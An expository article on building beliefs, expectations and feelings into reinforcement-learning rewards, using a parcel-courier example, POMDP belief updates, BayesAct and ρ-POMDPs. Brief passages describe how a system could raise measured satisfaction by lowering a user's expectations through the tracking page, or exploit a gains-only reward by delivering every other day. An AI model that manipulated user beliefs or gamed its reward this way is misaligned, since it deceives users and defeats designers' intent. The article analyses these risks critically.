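# Encoding beliefs, expectations and other mental states in reward functions

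## Rewards, beliefs and expectations in sequential decision models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, uses numerical rewards to learn how to act. In standard models, the reward function calculates these rewards from the state of the world and the agent's action. But people also care about what they believe and expect. They enjoy looking forward to things, resent disappointments, and sometimes want to know facts they can do nothing about. Researchers in AI and economics have proposed several ways to include such concerns in a reward function, but they disagree about whether this is necessary.

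A small example brings out the difficulty. A user is waiting for a parcel that is worth 10 to them and arrives with probability 0.5. The user's satisfaction is the value of what arrives, plus any gain over the value they expected, minus three times any shortfall. Someone who puts the chance of delivery at 50% expects a value of 5, so a delivery feels like 15 and a missing parcel like −15. Other expectations give other numbers:

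| What the user expects | Satisfaction if the parcel arrives | Satisfaction if it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delivery | 10 + 10 = 20 | 0 | 10 |
| A 50% chance | 10 + 5 = 15 | 0 − 3 × 5 = −15 | 0 |
| Certain delivery | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 − 3 × 10 = −30 | −10 |

The courier delivers equally often in every row. If the user expects delivery with probability $q$, average satisfaction is $10 - 20q$, so it falls as expectations rise. Persuading a user who expects delivery with probability 50% to expect none adds 10 points. If the user still expected 50%, the courier would have to raise the true chance of delivery to about 83% to add as much. In *Thoughts and Players*, a survey of how economists treat beliefs, Molnar and Loewenstein call it a fundamental problem that changing reality often takes effort, while changing a belief is in principle trivially easy. They are discussing self-deception,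 but the same arithmetic applies to a system that controls the user's tracking page.

The satisfaction formula comes from economics. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, split a person's utility into "consumption utility", the ordinary worth of the outcome, and "gain–loss utility", which depends on how the outcome compares with a reference point. Their reference point is what the person recently expected. An employee who expected a salary of 60,000 dollars and gets 50,000 takes it as a loss, and a person who misses a concert they had expected to attend feels worse than someone who never expected to go. For a single good, the formula in Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, is

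$$u(w \mid r) = m(w) + \mu\big(m(w) - m(r)\big),$$

where $w$ is the outcome, $r$ the reference point, $m$ consumption utility and $\mu$ a function that is steeper for losses than for gains. The parcel example sets the slope of $\mu$ at 1 for gains and 3 for losses. Because the parcel's own worth counts as well, each unit of value matters twice as much below the expectation (1 + 3) as above it (1 + 1), in line with the two-to-one ratio that Kőszegi and Rabin treat as a conventional estimate of loss aversion.

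The parcel user compares the outcome with its expected value, whereas Kőszegi and Rabin compare it with every outcome the person thought possible and average the results. For a parcel that either comes or does not, the two methods give the same result. They differ when there is a middle outcome. If someone expects a coin flip between 0 and 100 and receives 50, comparing with the expected value gives a gain–loss utility of 0, while the averaged comparison gives −50 with the parcel's weights.

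The other choice is which moment's expectation serves as the reference point. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, a person who learns five minutes ahead that a long-expected 100 dollars will not come still feels the loss five minutes later. Chan and Toyoizumi (2021), in *An economic decision-making model of anticipated surprise with dynamic expectation*, instead let the reference point move as news comes in, as it does for a fan whose team falls behind at half-time and then wins. Suppose the van breaks down, the chance of delivery drops from 50% to 10%, and the parcel arrives anyway. Satisfaction is 15 if it is measured against the morning's expectation. If the user feels each change as it happens, the bad news subtracts 12, and the arrival then adds the parcel's 10 and a gain of 9, for a total of 7.

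### States, policies and values

The standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a world it can observe is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four components:

- a set $S$ of states of the world;
- a set $A$ of actions;
- a transition function $T(s, a, s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
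- a reward function $R(s, a)$, the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

The Markov assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Some authors also let the reward depend on the next state and write $R(s, a, s')$, but neither version of the reward function has an argument for anyone's beliefs.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that says how the agent acts in each situation. The return is the sum of rewards along one course of events, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

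$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the process has no end, and Kaelbling and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to a fixed chance, $1 - \gamma$, that the run stops after each step. The value function gives the average return from each state under a policy, and it satisfies

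$$V_\pi(s) = R(s, \pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s, \pi(s), s')\, V_\pi(s').$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. An optimal policy has the highest value from every starting state.

If the parcel problem is written as an MDP with a reward of 10 for delivery, the value of waiting is 0.5 × 10 = 5 for all three users. However, their satisfaction on delivery is 20, 15 or 10, and no function of the state "delivered" can return three different numbers. One could reply that the state is incomplete. According to *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the Markov property requires the state to contain the significant details of the past that influence future outcomes, and the user's earlier expectation seems to be such a detail. Adding it to the state is called state augmentation.

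### Hidden states and belief updates

The agent often cannot observe the state directly. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this by adding a set of observations and an observation function $O(s', a, o)$, which gives the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ leads to state $s'$. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the observation is the state itself.

An agent in a POMDP can keep a belief state $b$, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything it has done and observed. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

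$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o) \sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}.$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of the new state, the factor $O$ gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the parcel is either on today's van or still at the depot, with probability 0.5 each, and only a parcel on the van arrives. The tracking page shows "out for delivery" 90% of the time when the parcel is on the van and, because the page is unreliable, 30% of the time when it is not. The parcel does not move between the two places, so only the observation matters. If the notice appears, the probability that the parcel is on the van becomes

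$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.75.$$

If it does not appear, the same rule gives 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125.

When the hidden state can change, the belief update also depends on the transition function. Kaelbling and colleagues use the example of a robot in a corridor of four cells, where cell 3 is a recognisable goal and the other three cells look alike. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and it stays put if it hits a wall. It starts with a probability of one third on each of cells 1, 2 and 4. If it tries to go east and does not see the goal, its beliefs for cells 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. Cell 1 keeps some probability because the intended move may have failed.

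A belief state that the agent computes correctly is a "sufficient statistic", meaning that no further detail of the past would help the agent earn more reward. That result holds for rewards that depend on states and actions, but not for the parcel user's satisfaction. At the end of a day without a delivery, all three users believe that the parcel has not come, but their satisfaction is 0, −15 and −30 because it depends on their earlier expectations, which the current belief does not include.

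The theory also assumes that the agent's model of the world is right, but two of the three parcel users are wrong about the odds. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) count a system as having beliefs if its internal states can be read as probabilities that change according to Bayes' rule, and such beliefs can be consistent without being correct.

### The usual reward on beliefs

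Belief states turn a POMDP back into an MDP, one whose states are beliefs. This "belief MDP" needs a reward function of its own, and the usual choice is

$$\rho(b, a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\, R(s, a).$$

Kaelbling and colleagues explain that $\rho$ is the reward the agent will get on average, because a correct belief state gives the true probabilities of the states. They acknowledge that $\rho$ may seem to reward an agent just for believing that things are going well. An agent with overly optimistic beliefs would compute a larger $\rho$ but receive no extra reward.

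The function is therefore linear in the belief, so the reward for a mixture of two beliefs is the same mixture of their rewards. If the reward for a parcel on the van is 10, beliefs of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.125 give rewards of 5, 7.5 and 1.25. The tracking notice appears 60% of the time, so the average reward after checking is 0.6 × 7.5 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 5, the same as before. Under a linear reward, gaining information does not by itself change the average reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) applies the same construction to reward machines, which are small automata that track progress through a task. When the agent is unsure which stage it has reached, its reward is the probability-weighted average over the possible stages.

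Information can still be worth having. Suppose that the user must stay at home to receive the parcel, and that staying in subtracts 6 from the reward. Without the tracking page, staying in yields 5 − 6 = −1 on average, so it is better to go out and get 0. With the page, the user stays in only when the notice appears, which yields 7.5 − 6 = 1.5 on those days and 0.9 overall. The page is worth 0.9 because it changes what the user does. More generally, Kaelbling and colleagues prove that the best achievable value over a fixed number of steps is a convex function of the belief, made of flat pieces that each belong to one plan. This value therefore tends to be higher where the agent is more certain.

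Satisfaction in the parcel example is not linear, even if the user always knows the true odds. It is 0 when delivery is impossible and 10 when it is certain, so a linear function would give 5 at even odds, where the table has 0. *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees* (Yotam and Indelman, 2023) defines a more general reward as a weighted sum of the usual average and a separate, possibly nonlinear term that depends on the belief itself.

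### Whose belief, about what, and why it matters

"Belief-dependent reward" can mean quite different things, and some disagreements seem to come from running them together.

The belief in a POMDP is the agent's, but in the parcel example it is the user's, and the user may know less than the agent about where the van is. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use "cognitive state" for everything in a person that affects how they evaluate an event, including beliefs, preferences and emotions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people acting as judges compare examples of the agent's behaviour, and developers use their preferences to train it. The training procedure has to infer the unknown reward from these preferences. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) is about the judges'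 beliefs. If a judge wrongly thinks that the agent could have sped up the van, the error can end up in the inferred reward.

Beliefs also differ in their subject. A belief about where the parcel is concerns a hidden state, and evidence such as the tracking notice should determine it. An agent can also have beliefs about its own plan, for example that it will pay for express delivery if the parcel is late. These beliefs change when the plan changes, so the policy partly creates the expectations later used to judge it.

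Economists disagree about whether a belief matters in itself or only because it guides action. According to Molnar and Loewenstein, the mainstream view since the middle of the twentieth century has been that information has value only so far as it improves decisions. They contrast this with an older view, now back in favour with some economists, that beliefs are a direct source of pleasure and pain. In one experiment they cite, some people waiting for an electric shock chose a stronger one immediately over a weaker one later. The mainstream view cannot easily explain that choice, because the only drawback of waiting was dread.

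A task in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how beliefs guide action. An AI agent must find a red cylinder under one of four cups. Once it has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the cylinder, it should assign a probability of one half to each of cups 2 and 4. The final reward depends only on the answer, so the agent gets no reward for the belief itself, but the belief implies that it should lift another cup before answering. Models without the researchers' special training often did not act on their beliefs. Across the tests, they committed to an answer 3 to 68% of the time when the evidence was insufficient and they had just written that several answers were possible.

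### The main positions

The most conservative proposal adds the missing mental variable to the state and keeps an ordinary reward function. In *Affect Control Processes* (2013), for example, people's sentiments are state variables and one part of the reward depends on them. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, by Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, defines the reward directly on the agent's belief state, for tasks such as surveillance whose goal is to know something. Kőszegi and Rabin handle expectations about one's own conduct by looking for a personal equilibrium, a plan that is best for a person who already expects to follow it. According to a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan give agents "subjective" rewards that measure outcomes against prior expectations.

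Other positions concern whether and how engineers should use such rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers rewards computed from the agent's own belief states, provided that those states represent progress on the intended task. Carroll and colleagues object to making the user's beliefs and feelings the goal, as some designers would, because this leaves open which of a person's changing evaluations should count and can reward a system for influencing the person. Under the remaining position, rewards depend only on outcomes and information is "always a means, not an end", a phrase Araya-López and colleagues use for the view they depart from.

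## Making the mental state part of the state

State augmentation would fix the parcel example by including in the state both the delivery and what the user expected that morning. The definition of a Markov decision process allows this because it does not restrict states to facts about the external world.

Modellers already treat hunger this way. A meal is worth more to a starving animal than to a full one, so a biologist who models foraging can add a variable for the animal's energy reserves, which fall with time and rise with eating, and make the reward for a meal depend on it. Although hunger is inside the animal's body, the model can treat it as part of the environment, like the weather and the location of the food, because the animal cannot decide how hungry to be. By the same reasoning, an expectation can be part of the state if the agent influences it only by acting.

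The case for making the mental state part of the state is strong. All the planning methods and proofs for ordinary rewards still apply. The reward function puts outcomes and feelings on one scale, which makes the trade-offs between them explicit. The designer also has to specify where a feeling comes from and how it changes, which an instruction to avoid disappointment would leave vague.

### A parcel user whose expectation changes

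Suppose that the user waits for a parcel every day. The user's expectation $e$, in units of value, starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each outcome. If $x$ is 10 on a day with a delivery and 0 on a day without one, the rule is

$$e' = e + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - e).$$

Satisfaction is still $x$, plus any gain over $e$, minus three times any shortfall. Two days allow four courses of events:

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Satisfaction on day 1 | Expectation after day 1 | Satisfaction on day 2 | Total |
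|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Delivery | 20 | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| Delivery | None | 20 | 5 | −15 | 5 |
| None | Delivery | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| None | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two middle rows contain one delivery each. A reward for deliveries alone would rate them equally or, with discounting, favour the earlier delivery. With the expectation in the state, the later delivery scores 20 and the earlier one 5, because the early parcel raises expectations for the second day, when nothing arrives. An ordinary reward function on the larger state therefore expresses a preference for improvement over decline. With discounting, this preference holds if the discount factor is above about 0.57.

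The best policy now depends on the mental variable. For a courier with one parcel, two days and a discount factor of 0.7, delivering on the second day is better if the user's expectation starts below about 3.5. If it starts higher, delivering at once is better, because a first day without a delivery would disappoint the user too much.

The threefold weight on losses matters a great deal. If gains and losses counted equally, each day's feeling would be $x - e$, which is twice the change in the expectation, $2(e' - e)$. Without discounting, the intermediate terms would cancel when the feelings were added up over many days, leaving twice the difference between the last expectation and the first. That total is at most 20 in either direction however long the deliveries go on, so even a year of feelings would hardly affect which plan is best.

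This cancellation is the principle behind "reward shaping", the practice of adding intermediate rewards without changing the best behaviour. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) illustrates it with a marathon runner who wants to beat the previous day's time. If getting slower is not penalised, the best plan is to slow down and improve again, over and over. The parcel example has the same loophole if the reward counts only gains over the expectation. A courier who delivers every second day then earns about 6.7 per delivery, while one who delivers daily soon earns almost nothing.

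### BayesAct

*Affect Control Processes* introduced BayesAct, a model with a much richer set of mental variables. It builds on affect control theory, a sociological theory of how people feel about one another's roles and actions. According to the theory, members of a culture share stable "fundamental" sentiments, for instance that nurses are kind and fairly powerful. Events create "transient" sentiments, and people try to keep the two close together. Each sentiment consists of ratings of how good, powerful and lively something seems.

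BayesAct puts both kinds of sentiment into the state, along with ordinary facts about the task. In simplified form, its reward is

$$R(f, \tau, x) = R_x(x) - \lVert f - \tau \rVert^2,$$

where $f$ stands for the fundamental sentiments, $\tau$ for the transient ones and $x$ for the facts of the task. Suppose that a patient's fundamental rating for a nurse's goodness is 2, and that a curt reply has pulled the transient rating down to −1. The gap of 3 subtracts 9 from the reward. An apology that lifts the transient rating to 1 reduces the penalty to 1.

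The penalty is symmetric, so an unexpectedly kind act by someone with a bad reputation also lowers this part of the reward, whereas the parcel user enjoys pleasant surprises. Both models add mental variables to the state and use an ordinary reward, but they make different psychological assumptions, and the mathematics of decision processes gives no reason to prefer either.

### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

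Anyone who expects such additions to be enough can appeal to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward that the agent receives over time. If the hypothesis is right, it also covers goals that concern beliefs and feelings.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what one has to assume for this to be true. They start from a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

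- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one does not change their order. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

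Together they guarantee that every whole history has a utility and that better gambles have higher expected utility. The reward for each step can then simply be the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history. But this reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, they add a fifth axiom, "temporal γ-indifference". Suppose that history A is better than history B by some amount. Putting the same step $t$ in front of both must multiply that amount by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on nothing but the step. An earlier event can reduce how much the later difference matters, but it cannot reverse the preference or create one where there was none. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference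 satisfies all five axioms exactly when some reward $r$ and discount $\gamma$ give

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with step $t$ in front. They also provide a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

The parcel user breaks the fifth axiom. To someone who expects nothing, an empty day is worth 0, the same as no day at all. A delivery alone is worth 20, but a delivery followed by an empty day is worth 5. Putting the delivery first therefore changes the difference between an empty day and no day from 0 to −15, and multiplying 0 by a factor cannot give −15.

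If each step also records the expectation, the conflict disappears. An empty day at expectation 0 and an empty day at expectation 5 are then different steps and can have different rewards. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the designer who provides the reward observe more than the agent does.

### Which counterexamples a richer state removes

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found tasks that no ordinary reward can express. One way they define a task is as a set of acceptable policies. They then ask whether some reward makes exactly those policies optimal.

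One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the only acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. If a reward makes both of these policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the unacceptable policies, which take the same action in both states, are optimal too. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid has a similar problem. In both cases, the agent's current state does not record what it did before.

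Adding memory of the previous action to the state solves both problems, because the designer can then reward the agent for changing its action in the first task and for repeating it in the second. Bowling and colleagues attribute the two-state example to a violation of their fifth axiom and cite later work by Abel and others that removes the violation by constructing a suitable state.

More memory does not help with the other two-state example. The agent starts in the left-hand state, and action 2 keeps it there. The designer accepts only the policy that takes action 2 on the left and would take action 1 on the right. An agent that follows this policy never reaches the right-hand state, so it produces the same history as an agent that would take action 2 there, and no record of that history can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption, but people do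 seem to have them. A user might resent a courier who would have thrown the parcel over the fence if nobody had been at home. The state can record the user finding this out, but it cannot record the disposition itself.

Inexpressible tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets at each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. In summarizing the 2021 theorem, Abel and Ho state that every finite environment contains an inexpressible set, but the theorem shows only that some do. An environment with a single state contains none, because a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest always works.

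### Risk, limits and possibilities

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter test that requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, because learning algorithms in complex environments rarely find the best one. An ordinary reward can always make a single fixed, deterministic policy optimal.

Many people are averse to risk and would rather have 5 for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this by applying a concave function to the total, such as the square root, which makes the certain 5 worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no other reward function on the same states and actions can transform the return this way. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all conceivable courses of events alike, then one return is a rescaled and shifted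 version of the other, which rules out all the standard risk-averse utilities. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, which the state does not include.

Skalse and Abate mention an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state can be reached by only one path. There the reward can transform the return in any way, but they object that the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward would not work in other environments. Keeping a running total avoids most of this difficulty. Without discounting, a designer can add the total so far, $c$, to the state and replace each reward $r$ with $f(c + r) - f(c)$. In any environment, the new rewards add up to $f$ of the final total, apart from a constant.

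This method can't capture every form of caution. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between another 0 and another 1. It tries to maximize its average total minus a penalty for variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives exactly 1 every time, which is better if the penalty per unit of variance is above 2. To follow that policy, the agent must remember the first reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and recommend a larger state, which does allow an ordinary reward to make the cautious policy optimal. But with a penalty above 2, the agent prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1, yet prefers a certain 1 to a coin flip between 2 and 1. These preferences violate independence, so no reward for individual histories can reproduce the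 criterion across all gambles. Variance is a property of the whole distribution of outcomes and can't be computed from a single history.

A designer may want to limit distress instead of trading it off, with a rule such as "deliver as much as possible, but keep average distress below a limit". Except in trivial cases, no single ordinary reward on the same states can encode this rule, because Skalse and Abate prove that the only way to combine several rewards into one is a weighted sum, as when BayesAct adds its task reward and sentiment penalty.

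Skalse and Abate's last class of tasks is "modal", meaning that the reward depends on what the agent could do as well as on what happens. An example is the instruction to always be *able* to return to the starting point. They prove that for any given environment, some ordinary reward can express such a task. But no single reward expresses it in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. A designer could add a variable for "return is still possible", but would have to work out its value separately for each environment.

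A user may feel more secure knowing that an order can still be cancelled. If what matters is whether the order can actually be cancelled, the task is modal, meaning that it depends on what could happen. If only the user's belief matters, the designer can include that belief in the state, but then needs a rule for how it changes.

### Deriving the memory from the preferences

The designer in these examples simply picks a variable and hopes that it is enough. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, instead derives the variable from the person's preferences. Two histories go into the same group if they meet three conditions:

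- they end in the same physical state;
- the person values every plan for the future equally after either of them;
- they remain equivalent after any further step that both have in common.

Each group becomes one state of an enlarged model. Haskell proves that, under further conditions, including that the person's present and future selves agree, this grouping is the coarsest memory that still allows step-by-step evaluation. If the available actions also depend only on the enlarged state and some technical conditions hold, a policy that is optimal in the enlarged model is optimal among all policies that use the full history.

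The framework covers many familiar kinds of preference. In one of Haskell's examples, a person's habit moves a fixed fraction of the way towards current consumption, and enjoyment depends on the difference between the two. If that fraction is one half, the habit follows the same rule as the parcel user's expectation. In another, optimism raises a person's aspirations, which makes later consumption less satisfying.

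Abel and Ho offer a way to compare such models, using the distinction between syntax and semantics from linguistics. A reward of 7, like a string of letters, has no meaning of its own. Rewards are the syntax of a goal, and the preferences over policies that they induce are its meaning. So a reward on full histories and a reward on states with an added expectation can mean the same thing, but the second allows dynamic programming, which computes values one step at a time instead of comparing whole histories. Part of the dispute over whether a reward should refer to beliefs is therefore about notation, at least where a suitable state variable exists.

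### The costs

Adding a variable enlarges the state space. Abel and colleagues warn that rewards based on full histories suffer from the "curse of dimensionality", the rapid growth in the number of cases as histories get longer. A well-chosen summary of the history can help, but sometimes less than expected. The parcel user's expectation is a single number, but after two days it can be 0, 2.5, 5 or 7.5, one value for each possible history. After ten days it has 1,024 possible values, so the designer will have to round it or use a method that generalises between similar values. If the user remembered only yesterday's outcome, two values would be enough. BayesAct needs a far larger state space because it tracks three ratings each for the actor, the behaviour and the person acted upon, for both fundamental and transient sentiments. With ten levels per rating, these 18 numbers would have $10^{18}$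 combinations.

The variable is also usually hidden. A courier cannot read the user's expectation, so the problem becomes a POMDP. The expectation is part of the hidden state, so the reward can be averaged over the possible states as usual. The difficulty of estimating the expectation depends on the rule for updating it. If the courier knows that expectations move halfway to each outcome, but not whether the user started at 0 or at 8, the gap between the two possibilities halves each day and is 1 after three days.

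An error in the rule itself does not fade in this way. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and the courier again has one parcel to deliver within two days to a user who expects nothing. Delivering late is worth 18 whether expectations move halfway or only a twentieth of the way. Delivering early is worth 6.5 in the first case and about 18.7 in the second, so the better plan changes from late to early delivery. Designers therefore need a quantitative psychological law, but the economists' models differ even on whether a reference point should move when news arrives.

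People's choices may not reveal which law is right. In Haskell's example, anxiety is a person's subjective probability of disaster. It rises after a disaster and falls in normal times. If it moves halfway to 1 or 0 each time, an anxiety of 0.2 becomes 0.6 after a disaster and 0.1 after a normal period. Anxiety makes bad outcomes seem more likely and is also unpleasant in itself. Haskell notes that observed behaviour may reflect either effect. The difference matters to a designer because better information could correct a mistaken forecast, but anxiety is unpleasant even when the forecast is right.

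These drawbacks are all matters of degree, and a designer may accept them, but the remaining requirement is one of principle. Haskell's "transition consistency" requires that the next value of the memory follow from its present value, the action and the next physical state. The rule need not be rational, and in a more general model it could involve chance, as long as the probabilities depend on nothing else. Haskell leaves forward-looking targets to later work. A user who forms expectations by working out the agent's policy does not fit the current scheme, because two policies can then give the same history but different expectations. State augmentation works when the mental variable follows a fixed rule given the history, regardless of the policy that produced it.

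## Rewarding an agent for what it knows

An agent's belief about a hidden state is a mental variable that follows Bayes' rule, whatever the agent's policy. POMDP planners already compute this belief, so a designer can reward knowledge by making the reward a function of the belief, without adding a further model of the agent's psychology.

Araya-López and colleagues argue that some tasks call for such a reward. An agent that must locate a hidden object can succeed without ever seeing it, by looking everywhere else, but its current state and action do not show that it has succeeded. The designer could put the whole search history into the state, but that would create far too many states. Diagnosis often does not need such a reward, because an ordinary POMDP can reward a correct final guess. Surveillance never ends, so there is no final guess to reward. In exploration, the designer may not know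 what the agent will find and so cannot say in advance what the findings will be useful for.

### The ρ-POMDP

A ρ-POMDP keeps the states, actions, observations and probabilities of a POMDP and replaces the reward $R(s,a)$ with a function $\rho(b,a)$ of the belief and the action. With $n$ steps left, the value of a belief is

$$V_n(b) = \max_a \Big[\rho(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid a,b)\, V_{n-1}(b^{a,o})\Big], \qquad V_0 = 0,$$

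where $b^{a,o}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. This is the Bellman equation of the belief MDP, except that $\rho$ no longer has to be an average of state rewards.

The most common choice uses entropy, $H(b) = -\sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s)$, which measures uncertainty in bits. Since a reward should rise with knowledge, Araya-López and colleagues take

$$\rho_{\text{ent}}(b) = \log_2 |S| - H(b),$$

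which is 0 when all states are equally likely and largest when the agent is certain. For the parcel that is either on the van or at the depot, one look at the tracking page gives these figures:

| Situation | Probability | Belief that the parcel is on the van | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Notice appears | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| No notice | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.544 | 0.456 |

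The average reward after checking is 0.296, whereas the ordinary linear reward stayed at 5 on average. With two steps left and a discount factor of 0.9, checking is worth 0.9 × 0.296 = 0.27 and not checking is worth 0.

The agent gets more reward for bad news than for good news here because bad news leaves it less uncertain. The reward depends only on how concentrated the agent's belief is, so the agent gets as much for being certain and wrong as for being certain and right. This is harmless if the agent's model is right, but it matters for methods that reward language models for confidence.

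### What convexity does for a solver

Solvers for ordinary POMDPs store each flat piece of the value function as a vector. In the example where staying at home subtracts 6 from the reward, the vectors are (4, −6) for staying in and (0, 0) for going out. The first number applies if the parcel is on the van and the second if it is at the depot. The solver averages each vector over the belief and takes the larger result. Such a function is "piecewise linear and convex", and over any fixed number of steps its list of vectors stays finite. Each vector gives a lower bound at every belief, so computing a vector for one belief also improves the estimate for nearby beliefs.

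Araya-López and colleagues prove that if $\rho$ is convex in the belief, meaning that information never lowers $\rho$ on average, then the value function is convex at every horizon. For a finite list of vectors to represent the value function, $\rho$ must also be piecewise linear. The only change the standard exact algorithms then need is to combine the vectors for the future with those that define the reward. The entropy reward is convex but not piecewise linear, so a finite list of vectors cannot represent the value function exactly even with one step left, when that function is the entropy curve itself.

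Later summaries sometimes merge the two results. In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) write that a convex $\rho$ keeps the value function piecewise linear, which is true only of the narrower class. In *ρ-POMDPs have Lipschitz-Continuous ε-Optimal Value Functions*, Fehr, Buffet and colleagues (2018) state the results correctly.

Araya-López and colleagues approximate a curved reward with tangents. The tangent at a belief $b'$ is a vector that assigns each state $s$ the number $\log_2|S| + \log_2 b'(s)$. With tangents at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the average reward for checking the tracking page is 0.21 instead of 0.296. Adding tangents at 0.25 and 0.75 raises it to 0.294. The usual error bound doesn't apply because the slope of the entropy curve is infinite at certainty, but the team proves another bound that shrinks to zero as the tangents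 get denser. Planning multiplies the error by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 with a discount factor of 0.9.

Each tangent is also the expected score of a forecast. Suppose the agent must forecast a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that the parcel is on the van, and earns 1 plus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. A forecast of 90% earns 0.85 if the parcel is there and −2.32 if it is not. An agent that always picks the best forecast for its belief earns, on average, exactly the three-tangent reward. A piecewise linear reward for knowledge is therefore equivalent to an ordinary reward for good answers, as long as the agent does not see its score and learn the state from it. Fehr and colleagues report a general equivalence of this kind between piecewise linear ρ-POMDPs and a framework with ordinary linear rewards, so an agent in this class of tasks can be described either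 as valuing knowledge or as valuing correct answers.

### Thresholds, privacy and not knowing

Some sensible rewards are not convex. Fehr and colleagues give the example of a museum system that earns a reward for each visitor it has located with enough certainty. If the threshold is 80%, the parcel agent earns nothing when the notice appears, because its belief is only 75%, and earns the full reward when no notice appears. Going from 87.5% to complete certainty does not increase the reward.

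Privacy is another case, since a medical system may need to learn a patient's illness, $X$, without learning the patient's identity, $Y$. One possible reward is $H(b_Y) - H(b_X)$, where $b_X$ and $b_Y$ are the system's beliefs about $X$ and $Y$. The first term rewards ignorance of the identity and is concave, so information lowers its average. An agent that remembers everything cannot decide to forget, so it has to avoid observations that reveal the identity or let its information go out of date. If the concern is what an outsider could infer, the reward depends on the outsider's belief, and the designer needs a model of the outsider.

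Fehr and colleagues replace convexity with a limit on steepness. A reward is Lipschitz-continuous if there is a constant $\lambda$ such that

$$|\rho(b_1) - \rho(b_2)| \le \lambda \lVert b_1 - b_2 \rVert.$$

They prove that the optimal value function then has a similar limit over any finite horizon. A solver can use cones instead of planes to bound the value around each belief it has examined. But the guaranteed limit can nearly double with every step of planning. With a discount factor of 0.95, the limit after ten steps is about 680 times the one-step limit, so the value calculated at one belief only loosely constrains the values at neighbouring beliefs.

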